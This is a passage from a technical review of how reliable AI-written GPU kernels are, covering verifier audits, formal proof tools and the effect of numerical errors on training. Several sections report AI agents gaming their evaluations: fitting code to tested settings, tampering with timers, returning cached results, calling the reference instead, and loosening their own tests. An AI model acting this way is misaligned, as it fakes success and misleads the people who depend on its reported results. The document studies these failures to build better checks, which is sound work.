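The verifier has twelve checks, each for a property that a replacement for the PyTorch code should have. The reference is the same PyTorch code computed in fp32. The shares below leave out kernels to which a check did not apply.

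| What a correct kernel must do | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Put NaNs and infinities in the same places as the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Give correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work for other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running sum when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Stay within a calculated rounding limit when the order of additions changes | 351 | 13.7% |
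| Work in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat numbers extremely close to zero as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Give a correct sum on an input designed to expose a bad order of additions | 136 | 5.3% |
| Return identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | not tested | |
| Fit within the chip's registers and memory | not tested | |

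The examples contain only forward passes, so the gradient check could not be applied. This is a large gap for anyone interested in training, which depends just as much on the backward pass.

For sums, the scale of the data is multiplied by the factor from Shi's random-error bound with $\lambda = 8$, so the tolerance grows with the square root of the number of terms. The verifier skips any input that the PyTorch code cannot process.

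### What the 39.5% consists of

The 39.5% consists of 1,043 kernels. Of these, 868 mishandle NaNs or infinities, 126 give results that vary between runs, 25 write their output into memory they also use for other calls, 16 crash during testing and 62 don't run at all. Some kernels fail in more than one way, so the counts add up to more than 1,043.

These checks are all pass-or-fail, so they don't depend on a tolerance, but not every failure is a silent error. Excluding the NaN check leaves 229 failing kernels. Of these, 78 crashed or failed to run, which any user would notice, and 126 varied between runs, which harmless atomic adds can also cause. Only the 25 that reuse their output memory, about 1% of the total, are silently wrong with little room for dispute.

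But 1% is surely too low, because it leaves out the 608 kernels that returned wrong values on varied inputs. That check needs a tolerance, but the margin is wide on both sides. In a test that added errors of increasing size to a correct operation, the threshold was 147 times larger than a correct kernel's error and 57 times smaller than the error of a really wrong kernel. Some of the inputs are extreme. One RMSNorm kernel returns NaN when its inputs are around a million, although the right answer is an ordinary number. With the NaN check removed, 42.9% of the kernels still failed at least one of the remaining checks.

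### How well the result stands up

The verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's original test accepted, and accepted only 14 that KernelBench's test rejected. With KernelBench's newer fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the benchmark's test and failed the verifier. A test that was merely stricter would produce the same lopsided pattern, because it would reject more kernels and accept no extra ones. Shah and Shrestha are therefore mistaken when they argue that such a test would disagree in both directions. We can see from the 1,487 rejections how much the standard test leaves unchecked, but we need other evidence to judge whether the verifier's additional requirements are fair.

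As evidence on that point, the authors report that the verifier rejected all 19 kernels they had broken on purpose and passed seven of their own kernels. These seven are a weaker control than they seem, because the authors had used six of them to set the tolerances, and the check on shapes applied to only one. Still, the verifier did find a missing input check in one of the seven, which the authors then fixed. They also ran KernelBench's actual code on 1,030 kernels and got the same verdict as their copy 98.5% of the time. This shows that the copy is faithful, but it isn't evidence that the verifier works.

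The most useful evidence comes from the authors' review of the code for 31 kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted and the verifier had rejected. They judged 16 plainly broken and eight wrong only under a tight tolerance, and discarded seven as out of scope. They chose the 31 to cover every type of failure, so these proportions may not hold for all 1,487. Even so, a fair number of the 1,487 are probably debatable.

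### Which failures would matter in training

A kernel that hides NaNs gives correct results as long as nothing else goes wrong. Shah and Shrestha's training kernels produced NaNs twice during development, once because an exponent overflowed and once because a decay factor drifted above 1 and made values blow up over long sequences. The kernels passed the NaNs on, so the authors noticed and fixed both problems. If a later kernel had turned the NaNs into ordinary numbers, training would have continued with corrupted values.

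Low-precision running sums are a more direct threat because they produce errors on ordinary data. The verifier detects an fp16 running sum once a row has 2,048 elements, which is also the point where a running sum of ones in fp16 stops increasing. Many rows in a language model are longer than that.

Reusing output memory could be even worse, because training keeps results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. If two layers share a kernel that always writes to the same memory, the second layer overwrites the first layer's stored result, and the program computes the gradient from the wrong numbers. One matrix-multiplication kernel in the audit had a recorded fourfold speedup because it reused memory this way, and it passed KernelBench's test.

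Other failures are less worrying. Tensor shapes rarely change during a training run, so a kernel that works for only one shape may do no harm until someone reuses it with a different shape. Results that vary between runs make bugs harder to trace but aren't necessarily inaccurate.

### Why the estimates differ

The same verifier gave very different results on a second collection, a public archive of kernels from Sakana AI. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels that the archive marks as correct. All 213 failed the checks on number formats because they were written only for fp32. On the other checks, 43 failed, 37 of them on new shapes. Only one returned wrong values on varied inputs.

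| Kernels | What counts as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel (2,638) | Failing any check | 62.1% |
| Dr. Kernel | Failing any check except the one on NaNs | 42.9% |
| Dr. Kernel | Wrong values on varied inputs | 23.6% |
| Sakana AI (213) | Failing any check except those on number formats | 20.2% |
| Sakana AI | Wrong values on varied inputs | 0.5% |
| Li and colleagues, *KernelMutate* (548) | A discrepancy on any finite fp32 input | 25% |
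| Li and colleagues, *KernelAudit* | Wrong output on an input the task supports, after a strict test | about 4% |

A survey of AI benchmarks cited in *KernelBench-Verified* used test cases written by a language model and found that KernelBench overstated correctness on single-operation tasks by 31%.

Much of the variation in error rates comes from disagreement about which inputs a kernel has to handle, but the source of the kernels clearly matters too. Under the same check, the rate was 23.6% for one collection and 0.5% for another, a difference too large for the definition of "wrong" to explain. So AI-written kernels have no general error rate, and the rate in one collection doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. For training, the inputs that matter are those that occur in a real run, which random and extreme numbers only approximate.

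### What AI systems get wrong before testing

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written kernels before tests had removed the obvious failures. It gave five systems 176 tasks in 15 categories and tested the results on ordinary random inputs and on inputs in which about one number in a thousand was 50 times larger than usual. Much of the code ran but gave wrong results. GEAK, which revises its kernels over several rounds, produced running code for 68.8% of tasks but correct code for only 30.7%. Claude, with one attempt per task, produced running code for 45.5% and correct code for 22.7%.

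Five systems each tried six quantization tasks, and none of the 30 attempts succeeded. According to the paper, ten of the kernels compiled and ran, but all ten failed the accuracy check. Quantization stores numbers as small integers, typically with 8 or 4 bits, along with a scale factor that converts them back. A kernel has to choose the scale, round each number, do the arithmetic and undo the scaling at the right point, and a mistake in any of these steps gives plausible but wrong output.

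One of GEAK's kernels, which should compute the mean of $e^x$ over all its inputs, has the same padding fault as Sarkar's hand-written softmax kernel. This confirms that AI systems make at least one of the mistakes that researchers seed in their experiments.

More recent systems do better. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that GPT-5.6 wrote kernels that passed for 91.1% of 56 single-operation KernelBench tasks, and all of its kernels compiled. Agents have also written accepted kernels for Nvidia's quantization problems, so the zero out of 30 no longer reflects what AI can do. As systems improve, tests will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. According to a workshop abstract from PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, most frontier models now easily pass most of KernelBench, and testing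 is "hopelessly inadequate" for such tasks.

### Kernels fitted to their test

Many kernel-writing systems run a search that keeps a new version of a kernel if it passes the test and is faster. If the test contains only short rows, a mean kernel with a bf16 running sum can replace the fp32 version. Random edits would lead to the same result, but more slowly. A later version that fixed the errors on long rows would get no credit for it from the test, and the search would reject that version if it were any slower.

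*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often kernels that pass their tests are wrong, using 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the best kernel so far, along with its speed and correctness at a few settings, such as problem sizes, and wrote a new version. The new version replaced the old one only if it was correct at all of those settings and scored higher for speed. After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel at a setting the search had not used.

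In 53 cases, the search produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting kernel at the tested settings. Sixteen of those gains (30%) failed to carry over to the new setting, but only two of the 16 kernels gave wrong results there. The other 14 were correct but had little or no speed advantage, and many were slower than the starting kernel. The rate of silent errors at the new setting was therefore two in 53, or about 4%.

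Gemini wrote one of the wrong kernels, which ran 36.5 times faster than the starting version of a cryptographic task. It replaced slow divisions with multiplication by a precomputed constant, but the constant was off by 5 parts in $2^{33}$ on the path that the search never ran. Opus wrote the other, which had code for problems with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions and failed on the new setting.

None of the prompts asked the models to exploit the test, and the task descriptions required general code. But the models noticed what the test measured. One Opus kernel ran eight times faster than the original at the tested setting and 10% slower at the new one, and Opus described its fast path as being for "the benchmark case". A human engineer might well do the same innocently, since specialising code for common cases is ordinary practice as long as the other cases still work.

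Three task descriptions accidentally named the setting that Gallego had held back. Four kernels passed with code written specifically for that setting, so the 30% understates how often kernels were fitted to the test. When Gallego repeated those searches with corrected descriptions, the special code disappeared in all four cases. In one case, the kernel's speed at the held-back setting fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the starting kernel.

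Gallego also calculates how many settings a test would need before its score could be trusted. Suppose a test uses $N$ settings, drawn at random from all those that matter, that scores lie within a range of width $B$, and that the search receives $k$ bits of feedback in total. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the final kernel's true average score is then no more than $r$ below its measured score, where

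$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

More feedback lets the search choose among more possible kernels, which makes it more likely that one of them scores well only on the test. If the search runs for ten rounds and the only feedback is whether each new kernel beat the last, $k = 10$. With three settings and $\beta = 0.05$, $r$ is $1.33B$, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the measured score guarantees nothing. Reducing $r$ to $0.1B$ takes about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the search receives exact timings. These are worst-case numbers. In the experiment, 70% of the gains carried over even though each search used only a handful of settings.

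Hiding a few settings from the search helps if the model can't guess them. In two of the scientific tasks, testing at the hidden settings, sizes 192 and 1,536, exposed kernels that the models had tuned for powers of two. A simple text search for code that checks for particular settings also finds many fitted kernels, but it would not find a wrong constant. The 4% is a rough figure because Gallego ran everything on one type of Apple chip, with one search for each model and task, and none of the tasks came from machine learning.

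### Catching kernels that skip the work

A kernel can also pass its tests without doing the required calculation. Agarwal and colleagues found two such cases among their own results, both on KernelBench's softmax task, where the correct outputs are so small that zeros pass. One kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows of 393,216, so each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers believed for two days that it was their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times, which made them suspicious because no kernel could move the data that fast. Checking that each row adds up to 1 would have caught both errors.

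In *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends a more general check, which is to calculate the shortest time the chip could need. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes $2 \times 4{,}096^3$, or about 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion bf16 operations per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger of these times is the minimum, and a kernel that reports a shorter time has skipped work or been timed incorrectly. For example, the lab has seen a kernel that does nothing and returns memory that still holds the reference's answer.

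This check takes almost no effort, but it finds only extreme cases. A kernel that saves 5% by keeping its running sum in bf16 will usually stay well within the limit.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate a speed limit for each problem and flag any kernel that beats it for inspection. Many of their other safeguards respond to tricks they saw agents use. Some agents' kernels computed a result once, stored it and returned the stored copy during timing, so the test program now copies the inputs and shifts their memory addresses before every run. Other kernels did their work in a queue that the timer didn't measure, or replaced the timing function, so the program forbids extra queues and checks that the timing functions are still the originals. It also rejects all-zero outputs when the correct answer isn't zero, and a language model reads every submission for tricks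 the automatic checks might miss.

The safeguards flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reason, in 259 submissions, was computing in lower precision than the problem called for, such as fp16 instead of fp32, and converting the result back. Another 134 tampered with the timer, 100 hid work from the timer and 67 returned stored results. Kernels that manipulate their timing may still produce the right numbers, so not all of the 14.5% are necessarily wrong in the sense that matters for training. The figure also excludes anything the safeguards missed.

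Low precision is hard to classify as cheating because it is also a legitimate way to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it when the inputs and outputs have the same format and the result meets a tight tolerance. They set tolerances for bf16 and fp32 problems by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin. Whether a kernel counts as an optimisation or a cheat can therefore depend on the tolerance.

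### Human-written kernels and the labs' own code

Human programmers make these mistakes too, as the bugs in ExecuTorch and vLLM show. The best data on how often come from *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 300 resolved problem reports from seven libraries, including FlashAttention, Triton and Nvidia's CUTLASS. In 53 of them (about 18%), the software ran but did the wrong thing, for example by returning incorrect numbers. For FlashAttention, the share was 7 out of 28 (25%). Across all seven libraries, installation failures, build failures and crashes were each more common than this kind of error.

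The 300 reports were sampled from 3,181 that met the researchers' criteria, so the full set probably contains several hundred of this kind. That is enough to show that wrong results are a routine problem in widely used kernels. But 18% is a share of reports, not of kernels, so it can't be compared with the audit's 39.5%. Users notice crashes and report them, but a slightly wrong gradient may go unreported. Gao and colleagues also found that developers' usual testing and debugging methods are often too weak to identify low-precision errors. Established code also keeps changing. Vu and Tan (2026) point out in *Racer* that programmers rewrite the same operations for each new GPU generation, number format and kernel language.

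A fair comparison would put AI-written and human-written kernels for the same tasks through the same checks. None of these audits did that on more than a small scale. Shah and Shrestha came closest, with seven kernels they wrote themselves, but seven is too few, and they had tuned the verifier on most of them.

No study measures how often the kernels in AI companies' own training code are wrong. The audits cover public collections, which are mostly short forward-pass kernels that may never have been used to train a large model. Companies have strong reasons to test more carefully than a benchmark does, and they will notice a kernel that ruins a training run. But their kernels can be much longer, and training adds backward passes, the optimizer and communication between GPUs, which the large audits did not test.

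The risk also depends on how much AI-written code a training step uses. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled the training of a 14-billion-parameter language model, 64% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that were already close to optimal. Only 16% went to operations such as normalisation, where they thought a new kernel had a realistic chance of being faster. But running time is a poor measure of the risk. A language model normalises its data in every layer, so a small error in normalisation can affect all later calculations.

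To measure the real rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of the kernels in use at a company and test them on numbers recorded from its training runs, including the backward pass. Outside researchers don't have access to those kernels or recordings.

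## Can a kernel or a training program be proved correct?

A test runs a kernel on a few inputs, in whatever order the GPU runs the threads. A proof can cover every input of a given shape and every possible thread order. Researchers have built tools that produce such proofs for real kernels, including AI-written ones, often within minutes. Another tool proves that a plan for splitting training across many GPUs computes the same thing as the original model. Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, though, so they can't detect a kernel that loses precision.

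### Comparing formulas

The main method is symbolic equivalence checking. The checker runs a kernel with a symbol such as $x$ in place of each input number, so every output becomes a formula. It does the same with the reference and then determines whether the two formulas can differ.

Vu and Tan, who built the checker Racer, give the simple example of one program that computes $(x+y)^2$ and another that computes $x^2 + 2xy + y^2$. A computer algebra program subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the result to zero, so the programs agree for every $x$ and $y$. The check needs no tolerance, because the order of additions doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic.

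If the formulas differ, a single counterexample proves it. An old bug in vLLM affected rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. For some models the kernel should have paired each number with its neighbour, but it used the number half a row away. In a row of four numbers, $x_0$ to $x_3$, the first output should be $c\,x_0 - s\,x_1$, where $c$ and $s$ set the rotation, but the kernel computed $c\,x_0 - s\,x_2$. The difference is $s(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals 1 when $s = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

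Deciding whether two formulas are equal is very hard in general, but many machine-learning kernels produce formulas of a manageable kind. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, a checker developed mainly at Stanford and Microsoft Research. They prove that a program can always decide whether

$$\sum_i p_i(x)\,e^{h_i(x)} = 0$$

holds for all $x$, where the $p_i$ and $h_i$ are polynomials. Once the terms with the same exponent have been combined, the sum is zero everywhere only if every $p_i$ is zero. So Volta multiplies everything out, collects the terms and looks at the coefficients.

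This is enough for softmax. For two inputs, Volta can confirm that

$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}} = \frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}, \qquad M = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The left side is the textbook formula, and the right side is the version in flash attention, which updates $M$ and the total as it reads the row. Multiplying the top and bottom of the right side by $e^M$ gives the left side.

The formulas for a real kernel can be very long. A straightforward version of Racer's method did not finish within ten minutes on a softmax of only 4 rows of 64 numbers. Racer therefore proves one output correct and reuses the proof for every output whose formula differs only in its inputs. In one backward-pass kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 outputs, and checking time fell from 205 seconds to 17.

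Volta took less than three minutes on every kernel in its evaluation. These included a convolution kernel that an AI system had optimised over 13 rounds and three matrix-multiplication kernels from Claude Code. Volta proved each of these four equivalent to a simple reference in under a minute.

### Covering every thread order

Volta runs the threads in only one order and records which thread reads or writes each location in shared memory. It reports a race if two threads access the same location without a wait between the two accesses and at least one of them writes. For example, it reports a race in a softmax kernel whose threads add up each other's stored values of $e^x$ without first waiting for every thread to store its values.

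Driscoll and colleagues proved that if a run finishes without a race, every other order of execution gives the same output, so testing one order is sufficient. They checked the central step of the proof with Agda, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result assumes that the kernel's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the data, which is true of most matrix multiplication and attention kernels but not of sorting.

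A widely cited Nvidia tutorial develops seven versions of a kernel that adds up numbers. The last three leave out some waits because threads in a group of 32 used to run in step, which Nvidia later stopped guaranteeing. Volta found races in all three and proved versions two to four equivalent to the first.

### Bugs in production kernels

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 production libraries and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of those 76. Racer's comparison of outputs exposed 41 of the 82 bugs, and its checks for races and improper memory use exposed 35. Vu and Tan found the other six by reading code on which Racer had reached no verdict.

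The researchers also considered how other methods would do on the same 82 bugs. The "ideal test" in the table would try every possible input in a configuration that can trigger the bug and compare the outputs within a tolerance. No such test exists, so that column is the researchers' judgement. The other two columns come from running Volta and Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer, which checks a running kernel for memory errors and races.

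| Why an ordinary test can miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal test | Compute Sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It appears only at values that random inputs rarely hit | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| It depends on leftover memory or on settings the test never varies | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It writes outside the output that the test compares | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
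| Other reasons, such as untested code or races | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

The table favours Racer because it leaves out bugs that Racer missed but another method would have caught. It also shows that more than half of the bugs could have been found without a proof. In many cases the existing tests had skipped the faulty code or shared its mistake. Volta scored low mostly because it lacks features, and it stopped at an unsupported instruction in 41 of the cases.

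The remaining bugs are stronger reasons to use proofs. A backward-pass kernel in the library flash-linear-attention always writes 4,096 results in its last block. If the output has room for only 64, those 64 are correct and the other 4,032 overwrite whatever lies next in memory. A test that compares only the output passes, but the kernel may have corrupted another part of the program.

A bug in FlagGems, a library of operations for language models, shows that a wrong formula can produce an error smaller than the test tolerance. The library's normalisation kernel stores $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. To recover the variance later, it should compute $1/r^2 - \epsilon$, but it adds $\epsilon$ instead, so the result is too large by $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, a common setting, the error is 0.00002, well within even KernelBench's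 stricter tolerance of 0.0001. A symbolic checker can detect the bug however small $\epsilon$ is, because subtracting the correct formula from the kernel's leaves $2\epsilon$.

This error seems unlikely to compound over millions of training steps and make training fail, as Vu and Tan warn it could. The kernel uses the recovered variance to update a running average, and averaging values that are each $2\epsilon$ too large gives a result that is also only $2\epsilon$ too large. The error is a real bug, but a proof can't show how much it affects training.

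Racer proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) equivalent to their reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in their other configurations. It did not run 499 (20.7%), for example because their memory addresses depended on the data. But each proof holds only for the shape and number of threads that Racer checked, so Racer can miss a padding fault if the chosen row fills its blocks exactly. In some cases the reference was the same kernel with different settings, so Racer would miss any mistake common to both.

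### AI-written proofs

Another approach is to write a contract stating what a kernel requires and guarantees, then have a program called a verifier prove that the code meets it. Experts used to write the contracts and the hints for the verifier by hand, which is far too slow for AI-written kernels. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) gives this work to an AI agent.

The verifier, VerCors, uses permissions to prevent races. Each memory location has a total permission of 1, which threads can share. A thread can read with any fraction of the permission but needs all of it to write, so no thread can write to a location while another is using it. The agent has to work out how to divide the permissions among the kernel's threads, and VerCors rejects the proof if the agent gets it wrong.

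The agent proved that 74 of 100 AI-written kernels for KernelBench's level 1, the single-operation tasks, were memory-safe and free of races. It took about three minutes per kernel on a laptop. It verified none when it had neither its reference material on VerCors nor its notes from earlier proofs.

A failed proof is not good evidence of a bug. In 17 cases, the verifier's solver stopped without a result on contracts that seemed reasonable, and the researchers were able to verify one correct kernel by manually limiting the facts the solver had to process. In the other nine cases, the agent never found suitable permissions.

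ProofWright also caught a race in a kernel written by GPT-4.1 that had passed repeated tests. The race occurs only when the input's length is not a multiple of 4, and Compute Sanitizer did not detect it. But in the published code, the racing threads all write the same value to the same place, so the output would probably still be correct.

Proving that a kernel computes the right function was much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues managed it for 14 of the 100 kernels, and those 14 all handle each number separately, as ReLU does. For three more, they proved the first of two steps but not the second, a sum. Sums and other calculations that combine results from several threads need more elaborate proofs, which the system couldn't produce.

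Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, got further by having agents write in Kuiper, a language for GPU programs that contain their own proofs. Once the verifier accepts a program, another tool translates it into CUDA, the usual language for programming Nvidia GPUs. The agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, first wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's test. They then wrote the specification and proof, and revised them in response to the verifier's error messages. They produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's level 1 tasks.

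That success took considerable human help. People planned and reviewed the work, and much of the effort went into a library of verified parts that the agents could combine. After the first loss function was done, three others needed only about 60 lines each. The kernels are slower than hand-tuned code, which limits their use for now, because people usually write new kernels to gain speed.

### Checking how training is split across GPUs

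A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the training program divides its matrices among many and adds steps that exchange the results. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports bugs in this process from the records of three training frameworks: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Comparing the program's output with a reference doesn't work well for finding these bugs, because no single GPU could run the whole model to provide the reference, and a small trial may not trigger a bug that appears only at full scale.

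TrainVerify compares the original model, written as if for one enormous GPU, with the plan for running it on many. The plan covers a complete training step, including the backward pass and the optimizer. For every tensor $t$ in the original model and every input $x$, TrainVerify has to prove that

$$t(x) = \bigoplus_i t_i(x),$$

where the $t_i$ are the corresponding pieces on different GPUs. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the way the pieces fit together: the program may add them, join them end to end, or keep identical copies.

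Suppose four GPUs work in two pairs, and each pair handles half of the training examples. During the backward pass, the two GPUs in a pair each compute part of the same gradient and then add the parts. If one entry is 3 on the first GPU and 4 on the second, both should end up with 7. A program that skips the addition leaves them with 3 and 4, while one that adds across all four GPUs mixes in numbers from the other pair's examples. Both programs may run without raising an error, but neither satisfies the equation.

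To handle very large models, TrainVerify cuts the calculation into stages, proves each one separately and links the proofs. It also replaces huge tensors with small ones of the same structure, using an argument that the result carries over to the full size. Lu and colleagues verified plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Verifying the largest took up to half a day, which is short compared with a training run of weeks or months.

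TrainVerify assumes that each operation in the plan does what its name implies. It doesn't examine the kernel that performs a matrix multiplication, for example, or the software that sends data between GPUs. Racer or Volta could check many of the kernels. TrainVerify also assumes that the original model is right, so if a programmer leaves a term out of the loss, the verified plan will leave it out too. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a way to compare versions of a model written in different frameworks, which could expose some of these mistakes.

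### Rounding

Volta, Racer and TrainVerify all calculate with real numbers, without rounding. Volta even assumes that converting a number to another format leaves it unchanged. A mean kernel with a bf16 running sum therefore has the same formula as one with an fp32 sum, so a checker of this kind would accept it even though it gives wrong results on long rows. Precision faults were also the kind that KernelBench's test missed most often in Du and colleagues' experiment, so a kernel with a precision fault could easily pass both the test and the proof.

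Volta proves two softmax formulas equal over the real numbers, which don't overflow, but in fp32 the formulas behave differently for an input of 100. The textbook version computes $e^{100}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, which is too large for fp32 and becomes infinity. Infinity divided by infinity then gives NaN. The flash attention version subtracts the maximum input before exponentiating and gives the right answer.

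In one KernelBench task used in the Kuiper work, each output is a sum of $2^{20}$ (about a million) products. The output of a textbook kernel that adds them one by one differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5 and failed the test. A kernel that uses compensated summation reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both kernels provably meet the same specification, which requires only that the output approximate the exact answer and sets no limit on the error.

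The error of 53.5 in that task was probably small relative to the outputs. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as they do in many KernelBench tasks, the outputs average about 262,000 and the error is about 0.02%. Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as of order one, which would make the error catastrophic.

A default setting can have a similar effect. On recent Nvidia chips, Triton's standard instruction for multiplying fp32 matrices rounds the inputs to 10 fraction bits instead of 23. Five AI-written kernels failed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 for this reason and passed once the researchers requested full precision. Both versions of a kernel use the same formula, so a proof over real numbers applies equally to each.

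Proving statements about the rounded numbers themselves works for simple operations such as ReLU or taking a maximum. Some of the Kuiper kernels have proofs of exact floating-point equality (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its table). For sums, requiring exact equality would reject nearly every fast kernel, because fast kernels reorder the additions.

A proof could instead bound the error, but Driscoll and colleagues consider worst-case bounds uninformative because contrived inputs can make the error huge. For the task with a million products, the worst-case formula for fp32 sums gives a bound of $2^{20} \times 2^{-24}$, or about 6% of the total, when all the products are positive. That is about 300 times the difference that the textbook kernel actually showed.

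A sensible compromise is to check the formula with a symbolic proof and the rounding with a test that uses a calculated tolerance, such as Shi's numoracle. The two methods have largely different weaknesses. Numoracle missed misplaced constants on ordinary inputs because the errors were too small, but a symbolic checker can find such a mistake whatever its size. Numoracle can also catch a running sum kept in the wrong number format.

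### Other ways a proof can mislead

A proof shows that code meets its specification, so it cannot catch an error that is also in the specification. For example, ReLU can be written as $(x + |x|)/2$, but one contract printed in the ProofWright paper omits the brackets and requires $x + |x|/2$. The kernel printed below it uses the same formula, so it meets the contract but returns 3 instead of 2 for an input of 2.

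Chatterjee and colleagues argue that their system will never verify an incorrect program, because a false proof fails. But that guarantee covers only what the contract states. An AI agent translates the proved mathematics into the final contract, and people had to check the translation by hand. The system's mathematical library also defines tensors as lists of integers, another simplification that hides rounding.

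Agents may also look for ways around the proof. Early in the Kuiper project, some agents submitted programs that just called PyTorch's version, or wrote their own tests with looser tolerances. Kuiper's verifier also has a command, "admit", that accepts a step without proof, so the researchers searched every kernel for it and similar commands. The supporting library still contains a few unproved steps about which parts of the GPU can access which data. Martínez and Sorensen's main safeguard is human review of the specifications, which are much shorter than the kernels and can each apply to many of them.

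These tools still can't verify many kernels. Volta doesn't support square roots, which normalisation needs, and it checks only the first block of threads, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. VerCors can't yet handle the instructions for the GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits, which fast kernels rely on heavily.

Even a complete proof relies on other software that may contain bugs, such as the verifier, its solver and the translator from Kuiper to CUDA. Racer and Volta avoid some of this risk by reading PTX, the lowest-level code that Nvidia documents, so their proofs also cover mistakes a compiler made in producing the PTX. Nvidia's software then turns PTX into the chip's own instructions, and no proof described here covers that step. The proofs also assume that the chip carries out its instructions correctly, so a verified kernel can still return wrong numbers on a faulty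 chip.

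## What does a small numerical error do to a training run?

Training usually recovers from an occasional numerical error because later steps correct it. It recovers less well from an error that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, even if each push is tiny. A faulty kernel can easily produce such an error because it runs at every step and on every GPU.

### Random and biased errors

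Suppose a program does 10,000 additions, each with an error of about 0.001. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$. If every error is +0.001, the total is off by 10, 100 times as much.

Rounding up or down at random gives errors that average to zero, while ordinary rounding to the nearest number can give errors that all have the same sign, according to *Stochastic Rounding 2.0, with a View towards Complexity Analysis* (2024).

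A training run differs from a plain sum because each step computes a new gradient from the current weights. If an error moves a weight too far, the next gradients tend to move it back. Take a single weight $w$ whose loss is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The best value is 0 and the gradient is $hw$. If a bug adds a constant $b$ to every gradient, training settles where $hw + b = 0$, so

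$$w = -\frac{b}{h}, \qquad \text{extra loss} = \frac{b^2}{2h}.$$

With $b = 0.001$ and $h = 1$, the weight ends up 0.001 from its best value and the extra loss is 0.0000005. If $h$ is 0.0001 instead, the weight ends up 10 away and the extra loss is 0.005. The same bias does more harm where the loss is nearly flat, because the gradient there pushes the weight back only weakly. The weights of a real model affect one another, so the damage is harder to calculate, but the example shows why a bias may be harmless in one part of a model but harmful in another.

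The optimizer cancels some errors almost entirely. A bug that doubles every gradient hardly changes AdamW's update, because AdamW divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the bug doubles both. AdamW does not cancel a bug that adds a constant to the gradient or reverses its sign.

### How biased rounding ruined a run

Qiu and Yao studied a GPT-2 training run whose loss exploded after several thousand steps, a well-explained case of a tiny bias destroying a model. Programmers had been reporting the failure for more than two years. Qiu and Yao recorded the order of the training data in a failing run, reused it in every later run, and changed one thing at a time.

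The run still failed when the researchers processed flash attention's whole table of scores at once instead of in blocks. They then found that the spectral norm of the weight matrices (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector) was abnormally large in the attention part of the second layer. Using flash attention in that layer alone caused the failure, and replacing it only there prevented it. Six of the layer's 12 attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) were responsible, and computing the output of those six in fp32 kept the run stable.

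The error enters through the attention output. For each token, attention computes a score against other tokens, turns the scores into weights $P$ with softmax, and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. The result is the output $O$. The backward pass then computes, for each token,

$$\delta = \sum_i dO_i\, O_i, \qquad dS = \alpha P \circ (dP - \delta),$$

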